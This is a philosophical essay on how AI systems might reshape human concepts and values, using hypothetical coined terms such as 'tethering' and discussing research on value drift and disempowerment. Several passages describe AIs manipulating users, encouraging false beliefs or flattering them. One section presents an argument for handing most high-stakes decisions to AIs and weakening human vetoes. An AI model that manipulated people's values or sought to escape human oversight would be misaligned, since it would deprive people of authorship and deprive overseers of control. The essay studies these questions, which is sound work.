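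In other memoirs, humans face restrictions. In the fourth, they may study anything but can only inform the ants. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infection, and a fungus spreads. In the fifth, humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

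The seventh is the most relevant to deliberation about values. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council can't ask the ants, so it interprets their behaviour, and its members disagree about how. Conitzer doubts there is an answer, because ants that could understand the question would no longer be the same kind of creature. He thinks that if the Council instead decided to give the ants as much pleasure as possible, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

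The memoirs are thought experiments, and Conitzer says the comparison may not fit the AI that people build. Superintelligent AI might be only somewhat cleverer than people, who could then follow its reasoning with enough help and effort. He doubts this, and cites quantum physics as a sign that human understanding has limits, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it a century after its discovery.

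Unlike an ant that lacks the concept of a fungus, a person can notice that she is missing a concept. A committee member who doesn't know what "tavic" means can say so and refuse to vote. Quantum physics shows how useful this is, because physicists know which parts of the theory baffle them and can still test its predictions.

### When dependence is tolerable

A patient who relies on a radiologist to read an X-ray has several protections. A second radiologist can read it without hearing what the first one thought. Surgery or the course of the illness will often show who was right. If the patient loses confidence in X-rays, other tests are available. More generally, relying on a concept one can't unpack is tolerable when independent experts can apply it, outcomes reveal mistakes, and people can stop using it. A reserved deliberation period meets these conditions only in part.

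The committee could ask other AI systems whether a copy is tavic, but their agreement is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Three independent advisers who are each wrong one time in ten will all be wrong at once only one time in a thousand, whereas three copies of one model that make the same mistakes will all be wrong one time in ten. Systems that learned from much the same text probably fall in between. Over a long period, people could also train as experts on "tavic". They could then catch the AI applying the word inconsistently, but if they had learned it only from the AI's verdicts, they would have no independent reason to think that being tavic mattered.

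Outcomes help least, because the evidence needed to settle some questions will exist only after an irreversible choice. People can still learn from choices they can reverse. The committee could pause a copy of Ada for a week, restart it and ask what it thought of being paused, but it can't question a copy that the company has deleted.

A deliberation period seems better suited to letting people stop using a term, because no decision is due and the members can argue the case again without the word "tavic". Dropping the word gets harder the longer they have used it. A six-month assembly might have to reopen three decisions. A thousand years into MacAskill's long reflection, the word might appear throughout the law and in schoolbooks, and nobody alive would remember how people had sorted copies without it.

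A long period also gives people time to become less dependent on the AI. Sliwa points out that trusting a friend's judgement about sexist remarks can help someone learn to recognise them, as trainee doctors learn from a supervisor's readings of X-rays. People who start by asking the AI about every copy might come to apply "tavic" themselves and eventually define it, if the concept is simple enough for a person to learn.

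Until then, the committee can use "tavic" to find cases that deserve a closer look, and refuse to make any irreversible decision that depends on it. The colonies that died for lack of an antifungal show the harm such caution could do if the AI understands something important that people can't. The harm is small in the case of Ada's copy. If the only reason for deleting it is that it isn't tavic, the company can keep it in storage until someone can tell the committee what the word means.

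## Telling growth in values from drift induced by the AI

Refusing to rely on unfamiliar words can also do harm, because some of them, such as "sexual harassment", have helped people recognise a wrong. The philosopher Miranda Fricker tells the story of Carmita Wood, who left her job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department in the 1970s because a professor kept making sexual advances. According to the writer Susan Brownmiller, quoted on the Australian website BroadAgenda, a claims investigator asked Wood why she had left after eight years, and she was at a loss to describe it. She eventually said her reasons were personal, and her claim for unemployment benefit failed. Later she told a feminist discussion group what the professor had done, and every woman there had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, needed a name for the behaviour to advertise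 the meeting, and settled on "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls Wood's difficulty with the investigator a hermeneutical injustice. Wood could not make an important experience intelligible because her society had no shared concept for it. Some critics reply that Fricker overlooks women of colour who were already resisting such treatment at work, so part of the understanding existed before the term did. Either way, most people today would say that those who learned the term came to understand something.

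Suppose that copied minds have become common. A copy of Ada visits Ada's mother every Sunday and comes home exhausted. She asks an AI why, and it tells her the mother is "tethering" her, its word for expecting a copy to keep up the original person's relationships. She repeats the word to other copies, who recognise the feeling and start meeting to discuss it. Ten years later, the law lets copies refuse all contact with the original's family. Many do, and most say they are glad the problem finally has a name.

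The two words' histories look the same from the outside. Each word was unfamiliar, spread because people recognised their own lives in it, and was approved of by those who used it. "Tethering" may be an advance too, since some copies may have been living another person's life out of guilt. But the word applies equally to a brother who rings every night for money and a mother who hopes for a visit at New Year, and the AI may have produced it only because its training rewarded answers that took the user's side.

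A change in the copies' values is growth if it happened because they understood their situation better, and induced drift if the AI's influence caused it without giving the copies reasons they could accept as their own. Philosophers dispute the criteria for both. Whether drift that happened to lead to the truth would be a loss is a separate question.

### Judging a new concept by itself or by older ones

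Anyone judging whether the copies' values have grown must use some set of concepts, and the change looks like growth when judged with the new concept. A copy who thinks in terms of tethering will find examples everywhere, such as unwelcome phone calls and birthday dinners, and each will seem to confirm that she needed the word. But she uses the concept to identify these examples, so they are not independent evidence for it.

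A change in values can be an improvement even if it looks like a mistake by the older concepts. By those concepts, a copy who used to love her mother and now treats a Sunday lunch as an injury seems to have made a mistake. An office manager in 1970 could have said much the same about "sexual harassment". He had the concepts of flirting, rudeness and private matters, and by those standards the women had become oversensitive. If a change in values had to satisfy the concepts it replaced, nobody could improve their values by learning a new concept.

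But Wood could still have used the older concepts to say that a man with power over her job kept making advances, that she dreaded going to work, and that the men in the department did not have to put up with this. People in 1970 already cared about fear and unfairness. The new term brought these facts together and made it harder to dismiss each one as a private misfortune.

Ada's copy can also restate her complaint by saying that she is tired, feels guilty when she cancels, and never chose this mother. People who don't have the word "tethering" can weigh those reasons, but the reasons do less to explain why the mother who hopes for a visit at New Year belongs with the brother who wants money. Restating a complaint in older words can therefore show that a new concept responds to something people already cared about. It can't fully settle whether the concept groups the right cases or gives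 them the right weight, and a new concept often matters mainly because it changes both.

Perhaps we could instead use facts to tell growth from drift. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every fact that could affect the desire, drawing on current science, public evidence and logic. Brandt called the process value-free because nobody tells the person what to want.

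David Velleman criticised this definition in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), arguing that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they desire. Every morning, Ada's copy could remind herself either that she spends three hours each Sunday with a woman who wants her to be someone else, or that she spends them with a woman who lost her daughter and is happy to hear her voice. Both descriptions could be accurate, but after a month of the first she might want to stop the visits, and after a month of the second she might want to stay longer.

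A defender of Brandt could ask her to go through both descriptions. That would be fairer than using one, but many other descriptions are possible, and somebody has to choose which to include and how often to repeat them. If she gets her descriptions from the AI that coined "tethering", those descriptions will already sort the facts by the concept she is trying to assess.

### Approving of the change afterwards

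A simpler test is to ask people later whether they are glad their values changed. This respects their judgement, and it correctly counts the change in values from the concept of "sexual harassment" as growth. It also counts the change from "tethering" as growth, because most copies are glad of it.

Copies of people may approve of their new values, but their approval would be better evidence of growth if it did not depend on the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that after people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. The copies have no tradition to tell them what they owe the original's mother, so their preferences about this are likely to be uncertain. A copy who has stopped answering the mother's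 calls also has a motive to approve of the concept that justified doing so.

People's approval of a concept is worth more if they can compare life with it to life without it. A woman who had worked in offices both before and after the 1970s could do this, and so could a copy who had visited happily for years before she heard of tethering. Someone who learned the word at school has nothing to compare it with. If people have used a concept for years and then dropped it, their reasons are also worth hearing, because they had to overcome a habit. But even someone who remembers her old view interprets it using her new concepts, so a copy may look back on years of pleasant Sundays and conclude that she had failed to notice the tethering.

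### Freedom to turn back

Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it came about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones. She uses "legitimate" to describe the process behind a change, much as an election can be legitimate whoever wins.

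Ammann gives two examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Only Elsa's change seems objectionable, and Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

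Daniel also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of a value that he could not yet fully appreciate. Wood had something similar when she felt, before she could say how, that the professor had wronged her. By Ammann's standard, Wood's discussion group did well because the women looked for an explanation, chose the name themselves and could have dropped it.

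Ada's copy does nearly as well. She felt that something was wrong, asked about it freely and could have ignored the answer. Perhaps she is closer to Ammann's third character, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Finley didn't set out to change, and the company that built the system had its own commercial aims. Ammann thinks this case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change. But the AI that coined "tethering" only answered a question, and may have had no aim beyond being helpful.

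The ability to turn back is also less useful when a concept has changed. People turn back when they notice that something has gone wrong, and concepts affect what they notice. Ammann discusses a related problem that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. A school that starts to measure learning by grades will direct its attention to whatever affects grades, and its teachers may gradually stop noticing whether pupils are curious. They are still free to value curiosity, but they see fewer of the failures that would prompt them to rethink the grades. Similarly, a copy who sorts her week into tethering and free time may come to overlook the afternoons she enjoyed.

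Ammann thinks that preventing legitimate value change is also a harm, so she doesn't conclude that AI should leave people's values alone. She relies partly on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds. A company that lets an AI screen job applicants by fixed criteria may never meet the unusual applicant who would have shown that the criteria were too narrow. An AI assistant that recommends hobbies to suit a man's existing values may stop him from discovering new values.

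An overcautious AI might have failed Wood in this way. If she had asked a chatbot to help with her claim, and it had strict instructions to use only concepts she already had, it might have written her an excellent letter about her personal reasons.

Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes. She thinks nobody should press a button that instantly makes everyone peaceful unless the people it affects can back out. She also calls self-determination a starting point, not a complete test. It is fairly easy to apply to Elsa's cult, but much harder to apply to a person who freely adopts a word and then sees the world through it.

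### Signs of distortion in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to form inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentic to their values, or act against those values. In their hypothetical example of an inauthentic value judgement, someone knows that a forest is ecologically important, but an AI unconsciously pressures them into thinking that economic needs should come first.

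Transcripts rarely show what a person's authentic values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They looked at how far people handed their value judgements over to the AI. At the lowest of four levels, the AI helps someone clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the moderate level, someone regularly asks it to decide what is right, for example whether they are a good person. At the severe level, they systematically hand over their moral judgement and might say they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

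Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. For value judgements, the rate was lower but still above 1 in 10,000. Milder cases were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When people asked for moral verdicts, the AI most often judged someone's character, using labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and people seldom pushed back.

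An AI model rated the conversations, and the check on its accuracy was lenient. On a four-level scale, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a rater who called every conversation "mild" would also meet that standard in all but the severe cases. An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

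Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found that people had acted on false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent messages the AI wrote for them and then told it that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement, but they warn that this proves little, because they could only detect one if the person recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted a distorted value would not see any harm to report.

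Their findings also count against relying on approval. Most people who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, with the AI's encouragement still expressed belief in them, not regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average.

These signs can identify someone who asks a chatbot a hundred times whether her boyfriend is a bad person, but they work less well for the two new words. If Wood had asked a chatbot whether she was wrong to be upset, and it had answered that the professor was sexually harassing her, it would have morally judged someone it had never met, which the researchers treat as a warning sign. Ada's copy asked one question about being tired, got one word in reply and did the rest of her thinking with friends. A rater would probably see little wrong with that conversation.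 The word changed a society through thousands of exchanges, most of them between copies, and no single transcript would show that change.

The idea of authentic values raises the problem of old and new standards again. Sharma and colleagues define authentic values as the deep principles that guide someone across many situations, and think each person has to discover them for herself. This fits Wood, who presumably cared about fair treatment long before she had the term. But Ada's copy may care about both loyalty and independence, and the word "tethering" affects which of them she thinks is at stake in a Sunday visit. Knowing her deepest principles would not show which description of the visit was authentic.

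### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Another possibility is to compare an AI's influence with an influence that people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this comparison, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. (This is Luke Hewitt, not the Hewitt who taught new words to Gemma.) In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

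The essay *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an AI should influence its users much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. People who disagree about tax can still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change someone's mind.

To test this, they took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. These included giving every adult $1,000 a month and ending emissions from coal by 2035. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six chatbots. Three quarters discussed a policy topic with their chatbot for about ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

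Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the policy conversations too, and there was no sign of this pattern after conversations about travel. The six chatbots had similar effects. But the polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations (up by 0.03).

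Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. It may also matter who else takes part. In a deliberative poll about tethering, Ada's copy might have to sit beside somebody's mother and hear what the visits mean to her, and the mother would probably be harder to disagree with than a chatbot.

The researchers caution that agreement with the polls wouldn't prove that a chatbot had persuaded people with good arguments, since bad arguments could also move people in the right direction. A different random sample might have changed its mind differently, and where a chatbot and a poll disagree, the chatbot may have the better information. They therefore treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, and don't recommend training models to match the polls.

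The method is harder to apply to new concepts. Organisers have to choose the wording in advance, because they can only measure a change if they ask the same questions before and after the discussion. Organisers in 1970 might have asked whether the law should regulate flirting at work. Most people would probably have said no, both before and after deliberating. An AI that introduced the concept of sexual harassment would have moved people away from the poll's result, and the comparison would have counted against the AI.

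With "tethering", the error could go the other way. If organisers held a poll after the word had spread, they would probably use it in the questions and briefing materials. People who talked to each other and people who talked to the AI might then change their minds in the same direction because both groups were using the AI's concept, and their agreement would look like independent support.

A balanced discussion may be better suited to testing an existing concept than to developing a new one. The women in Wood's group had all had similar experiences, and nobody was there to speak for the professor. If organisers had insisted on balance from the start, the women might have spent the meeting defending their right to be upset. The group had no power over the professor, though, and its members still had to convince employers, courts and the public, who also heard from the other side.

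### Which self sets the standard

All of these comparisons need a fixed point, and an AI that advises one person for years has to choose that point for her. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lang considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. He imagines one that models both the person as she is and the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them.

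Lang calls the difficulty with this the anchoring problem. The adviser could "drop anchor" and hold its user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she now wants to become. An adviser that drops anchor would have kept reminding Wood that she valued discretion and getting on with her colleagues. A week after Ada's copy first heard of tethering, an adviser that chases the horizon would help her write a letter cutting off her mother.

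Lang adds that people's ideas of who they want to be are often vague, contradictory and unstable. The adviser has to work out whether someone who no longer visits her mother has changed her values or is only failing to live up to them. If the adviser also supplied the concept, it may mistake its own influence for the person's aspiration. For example, after teaching Ada's copy to see visits as tethering, it may record that she wants to be untethered.

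He recommends what he calls co-reasoning, a middle way between obeying the user and deciding for her. The adviser points out where her stated values, her hopes and her behaviour conflict, and asks her to explain. It accepts a radical change of direction only with a radical justification, such as a transformative experience (one that changes what a person cares about). This should protect people against a sudden takeover of their values, as in Elsa's cult.

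But a change of concept may not look radical. Ada's copy could say both before and after the change that she values family, honesty and independence, in that order. Only her idea of family has changed, because she no longer counts the original Ada's mother as her own. An adviser that compared the two lists would see no difference. To detect the change, it would have to ask about particular people and Sundays, and keep her earlier answers in her own words.

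Even then, the adviser has to choose how to phrase its question. It could ask why she has stopped seeing her mother, or why it took her so long to stop seeing the original's mother. Each wording relies on one set of concepts, and she may not notice which.

### What each criterion can detect

Some of these criteria judge the process by which values changed, and others judge the result.

| Criterion | Judges | Can miss a change of concept because |
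|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | The result | the new concept may have produced the approval |
| Self-determination | The process | people can freely adopt a concept that hides its own faults |
| Signs of distortion | Mainly the process | one word in a harmless conversation leaves few signs |
| Agreement with deliberative polls | The result, compared with that of a trusted process | the organisers' questions already use somebody's concepts |
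| Continuity with a past or present self | The result | a list of values can stay the same while its words change meaning |

Using several criteria together should catch more drift than using one. Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering. Elsa's love of jazz fails at least one of these criteria, and so do the conspiracy theories that Claude encouraged. But "tethering" could meet all five. The copies have coherent views and approve of them, their exhaustion is real, the AI wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, and the copies have more freedom than before.

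The copies could learn more by taking fifty examples of tethering and describing each without using the word. Described this way, most of the clear examples of "sexual harassment" would involve fear, humiliation or a threat to somebody's job. If the examples of tethering turned out to be twenty cases of bullying and thirty of ordinary affection, the copies would have a reason to narrow the word without giving it up. People have narrowed "sexual harassment" too, in long arguments over whether one crude joke is enough.

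This exercise would not settle every case. One copy might agree that her mother is kind, the visits are short and nobody is pressing her to come, and still believe that a copy owes the original's family nothing. She could explain this using only words that people had before the AI coined "tethering". Her friends could understand her and still disagree about whether the new word had helped her see something true or had only made her colder.

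## Whether being steered by better concepts is a loss

A frog can lay more than a thousand eggs in spring, and nearly all of the tadpoles soon die. Suppose the AI systems people use every day start calling these deaths "infant mortality", but never say that anyone should prevent the deaths. A generation later, most people see a pond in spring as a disaster, and governments spend large sums on keeping tadpoles alive. Suppose also that people used to be wrong about this and are now right, because tadpoles suffer and their suffering matters. The AIs have steered people to a better view, but it is unclear whether people lost anything by reaching it this way.

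### If there is a truth to find

Someone who believes in moral truths can argue that people lose nothing when better concepts steer them. Nobody minds that a Danish botanist coined the word "gene", because it helps biologists understand inheritance. If thinking of tadpoles as infants helps people reach the right moral view of them, it shouldn't matter that an AI suggested it first. And since able, confident people have often been wrong about morality, refusing better concepts might be riskier than accepting them.

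In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves. By "morally reflective" he means AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to, instead of preserving the values people have today. He thinks such AIs could be more virtuous than people, since their designers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

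Bentham's Bulldog thinks a single moral mistake could lose almost all of the future's potential value. According to totalism, the best population is the one with the most total welfare. According to critical-level theories, adding a happy life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. If totalism is true, the world a critical-level theorist would build might have about 1% of the value it could have had. If a critical-level theory is true, the totalist's ideal world might be worse than an empty one. He guesses that a future nobody steers by any moral view would be worth less than a tenth as much as one that follows a compromise among reasonable theories. That compromise future would itself be worth less than a tenth as much as the best one. These guesses will most worry people who think value keeps growing with the number of happy lives.

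Bentham's Bulldog expects that if people kept the decisions and took advice from AIs, they would ignore the advice they most need. Almost all sentient beings are wild animals, and most people have never thought about whether these animals' suffering matters. He predicts that most people wouldn't care much even if a superintelligent AI told them it mattered a great deal. He compares a human veto over such an AI to letting a beginner overrule chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

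The AIs in the tadpole story got round this problem by giving people a concept instead of advice. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose this. People who hand a decision to an AI know they have done so and can still disagree with it, whereas those who have come to see tadpoles as infants still make the decision and probably believe they reached their view by themselves.

His essay sets six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

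- There is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing aims of their own.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find the moral truth.
- They remain willing to change their values.
- Their preferences are otherwise stable and consistent.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make.
- They have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company.

The second condition is the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and wants the AIs to hold some moral views that people don't. But unusual views could come from a badly drawn concept as easily as from insight. Philosophers who had grown up thinking of tadpoles as infants would also probably be impressed by an AI that shared this view.

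His follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues in reply that people evidently know some philosophy, and that AI can plausibly copy whatever allows them to know it. He also suggests that governments could require AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan before handing over power. He thinks an AI that could discover moral truths could also tell people whether there are any.

If there are none, he would have AIs imitate a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. This makes his proposal less dependent on moral truth, but people who think of tadpoles as infants might favour theories that give more weight to very short lives. An AI that supplied that concept would then have influenced how seats were divided in the parliament it was meant to obey.

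### Extending concepts in a human way

Philosophers often take a concept that people understand in familiar cases and work out how it applies to an unfamiliar one. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, argues that advanced AIs will have to do a lot of this. There may be no objectively correct way to do it. He gives the example of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will answer differently, but so might people who share the same values and extend them differently. People can still care a great deal about how an AI extends a concept, because they have their own way of extending it, even if they can't describe it.

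The word "infant" shows how this could happen. A human infant is very young and also has someone responsible for looking after it. Tadpoles are very young too, but most frogs abandon their eggs. An AI might extend the concept to other animals based on age, whereas people who thought it over might have extended it based on care. The AI and the people could agree on every fact, including how much a tadpole feels, and still disagree about whether its death counts as the death of an infant.

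Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind people would endorse on reflection. He expects a superintelligent AI to know how people would extend a concept, so the main difficulty is getting it to extend the concept the same way. Teaching this may be more like bringing someone up in a particular culture than like teaching mathematics, where any intelligent species might reach the same answers.

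If he is right, the people in the tadpole story may not have ended up with the right view. Without an objective answer about how far a moral concept extends, the remaining standard is what people would accept on reflection. The AIs may have moved the people in the story away from that standard without saying anything false.

Carlsmith is most worried about the concept of manipulation. He thinks that AIs systematically manipulating people would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is a less clear case. An AI that could predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser would constantly face cases nobody has considered.

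An AI could not always ask people what to do. A case might involve a million bots interacting through a data structure too complicated to explain, or there might be no time. The wording of the question could also decide the answer. People might say yes to "May we compare tadpoles to babies?" and no to "May we change how you feel about tadpoles?", so an AI that could predict both answers would be choosing the answer when it chose the wording. It would need its own concept of manipulation and would have to extend that concept, in ways people would endorse, to cases they can't follow. If AIs had also taught people that only lies count as manipulation, nobody would object that calling tadpole deaths "infant mortality" is manipulative.

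A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* replied that a world facing this problem would already be absurdly dangerous. Carlsmith doesn't think people can postpone the problem, because even the AIs that help with safety research will be able to manipulate the researchers.

He also thinks it is possible to ask too much of an AI's concepts. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might still behave honestly in every case that matters. Borderline cases also tend to matter less. For example, a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation may or may not be alive, but it lacks most of what people value about living things. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that AIs probably learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to guide their behaviour later. This is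 reassuring about ordinary cases, but tadpoles are a borderline case of infants and there are an enormous number of them, so a small difference in the concept of an infant could redirect a lot of money.

An obvious objection is that people's own ways of extending concepts have led to terrible mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog compares preserving today's values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. He argues that values will drift if nobody preserves them, so AIs can't be blamed for making the future strange. Conitzer's story of the ants also suggests that human concepts may be too limited to guide a superintelligent AI.

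But human-like philosophy would preserve a way of changing one's mind, not today's conclusions. Someone who thinks eating meat is fine can reflect and decide that it is wrong. This answers the comparison with the Egyptians fairly well. It helps less with the fact that people reflect in different ways, which Carlsmith accepts. He thinks the question of whose philosophy an AI should use is much like that of whom it should serve, and he doesn't try to settle either. But if several conflicting human ways of extending a concept are acceptable, he needs to explain why an AI's way couldn't be acceptable too.

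### Concepts always come from somewhere

Someone or something will always shape people's concepts, so conceptual engineers can say that it may as well be someone trying to improve those concepts.

Conceptual engineers disagree about what counts as an improvement. Manuel Gustavo Isaac has proposed judging at least some projects by cognitive efficacy, roughly how well a concept helps people think, instead of by truth and knowledge. *Don't count truth out just yet* (2022) replies that he hasn't shown truth and knowledge to be unimportant. Even an engineer with the right standard could go about the work in the wrong way.

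Kitsik accuses some conceptual engineers of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people form beliefs, without consulting them, to improve their understanding. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury because jurors would give them too much weight. Kitsik thinks people have a right to govern their own minds. They could reasonably resent someone who reshaped their concepts when she could have explained and argued instead, even if her concepts were better. The philosopher Rachel Sterken, for example, suggests that reformers can talk as if a word already had the meaning they want, and the AIs did much the same with "infant mortality".

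One reply Kitsik considers comes from defenders of nudging, who point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. Similarly, if well-meaning engineers leave concepts alone, chance or less friendly people will shape them. Kitsik answers that the engineers could instead tell people how concepts affect their thinking and suggest changes, with reasons.

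Some people would rather not be consulted, since thinking about words takes time. Kitsik compares this to hugging. Many people enjoy an unexpected hug, but that doesn't entitle anyone to hug strangers whose wishes they don't know.

Kitsik takes harm to other people more seriously. Some sports fans use rape as a metaphor for a heavy defeat, which encourages false ideas about rape that hurt victims. She thinks a campaign against the metaphor is probably justified, even if it relies partly on social pressure. She is more doubtful about activists who use dictionaries and institutions to impose Haslanger's definitions of "woman" and "man", because people can reasonably disagree about whether those words should bring gender inequality to mind. The tadpole case falls between these two. If tadpoles suffer, the harm is enormous, but reasonable people could disagree about whether to think of them as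 infants.

Kitsik's charge of paternalism also requires someone to shape people's beliefs deliberately. A company was being paternalistic if it chose the phrase "infant mortality" to make people care about tadpoles, but nobody was if the AIs used it for the deaths only because their training made it likely. Once a company discovered the phrase's effect, it would have to decide whether to keep using it, and any further influence would be hard to call accidental.

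*Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that people create, pass on, dispute and police concepts through constant work, in settings it calls conceptual economies. It rejects the picture of an engineer who takes a concept out of use, repairs it and puts it back, because people can improve a concept only from inside such an economy, by joining in the work.

It is unclear whether an AI can take part in deliberation as people do. On one view, it is simply another well-informed participant. But the women who named sexual harassment had to defend the term before employers and courts that could reject it. An AI can use one phrase in millions of separate conversations, and a user who persuades it to stop usually changes only her own conversation. This is a difference in power, though some people, such as the owner of a national newspaper, have similar power.

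Queloz and Bieber (2022) argue in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* that people can control how much power anyone has over conceptual change. Some fields need an authority that can impose a shared technical vocabulary. Elsewhere, liberal and democratic principles give people reasons to make new concepts hard to impose. By this standard, ordinary human influence is usually more legitimate than an AI's because many people share it and others can answer back. An AI would lose much of this disadvantage if people could answer it as easily as they answer each other.

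### When the result is good anyway

Suppose two countries adopt the same correct policy on tadpoles. In the first, biologists, anglers and philosophers argued for forty years before people settled on the term "infant mortality" for tadpole deaths. In the second, people picked up the term from their AIs. If the second country is worse off, it may be because its people did not work out their view for themselves.

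People plausibly count as authors of a view if they had a real chance to help decide which concepts it would rest on. They don't need to have invented those concepts. Hardly anyone has invented a concept they use, and a woman who learned the term "sexual harassment" at school has lost nothing compared with the women who chose it. People in the second country could have objected to the phrase, but they didn't know there was anything to decide, so they didn't have a real chance.

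Part of the second country's loss is practical. The people in the first country know why they included tadpoles and left out seeds, so they have somewhere to start when someone asks about insect larvae. Good teaching might give people in the second country the same understanding, but it wouldn't change the fact that nobody asked them.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in decisions matters only because it leads to better ones. He points out that people don't expect voters who know nothing about cancer to help choose which treatments to develop. He also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of space. By contrast, the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Kitsik quotes, holds that autonomy matters more than well-being, so other people must not intervene even when they could secure someone's good better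 than she could.

Feinberg's view seems too strong here, but authorship could still matter. A woman might learn, after thirty happy years of marriage, that her parents had secretly arranged for her to keep running into her future husband. She might be glad they did it and still feel they had taken something from her. It would be odd to say she should have preferred to meet a man by chance and be unhappily married to him. If her parents had also arranged her friendships, her job and her opinions, though, the loss would be much more serious. People may lose very little by getting one good concept from an AI, but they would lose much more if most of their moral vocabulary came from it.

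### What would change their minds

Someone who thinks there is a moral truth should expect different minds to move toward it if they reflect well. Carlsmith suggests letting AIs reflect on their ethical views in a contained setting and studying what they conclude. If AIs with very different training and starting values kept reaching the same conclusions, he would have less reason to think that good ways of extending concepts are specific to humans. If small differences in their starting concepts led to very different conclusions, supporters of handing decisions to AIs would need a reason to trust one set of conclusions over the others. Neither result would prove anything about moral truth, since shared training data can produce agreement and people also disagree about questions that have answers.

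Conceptual engineers should care how much power AIs have over people's concepts in practice. *What's wrong with conceptual amelioration* (2026) argues that reformers tend to overstate the importance of conceptual change for social change. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, describes an influential psychological theory on which concepts follow the patterns people encounter. On this theory, people who learned to think of pit bulls as friendly would soon change back if the news kept showing attacks. Neufeld thinks lasting change is possible, because concepts also contain information about causes. If new concepts usually didn't last, an AI would be little more worrying than an advertiser. But an AI that also wrote much of the news could supply the patterns that made its concepts last.

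Experiments could test whether authorship has practical benefits. Researchers could compare how well people handle new cases when they developed a concept themselves and when they got it from an AI. If both groups did equally well, anyone who valued authorship only for its practical benefits would have no reason to worry about losing it. Those who value it for its own sake would need a different kind of argument.

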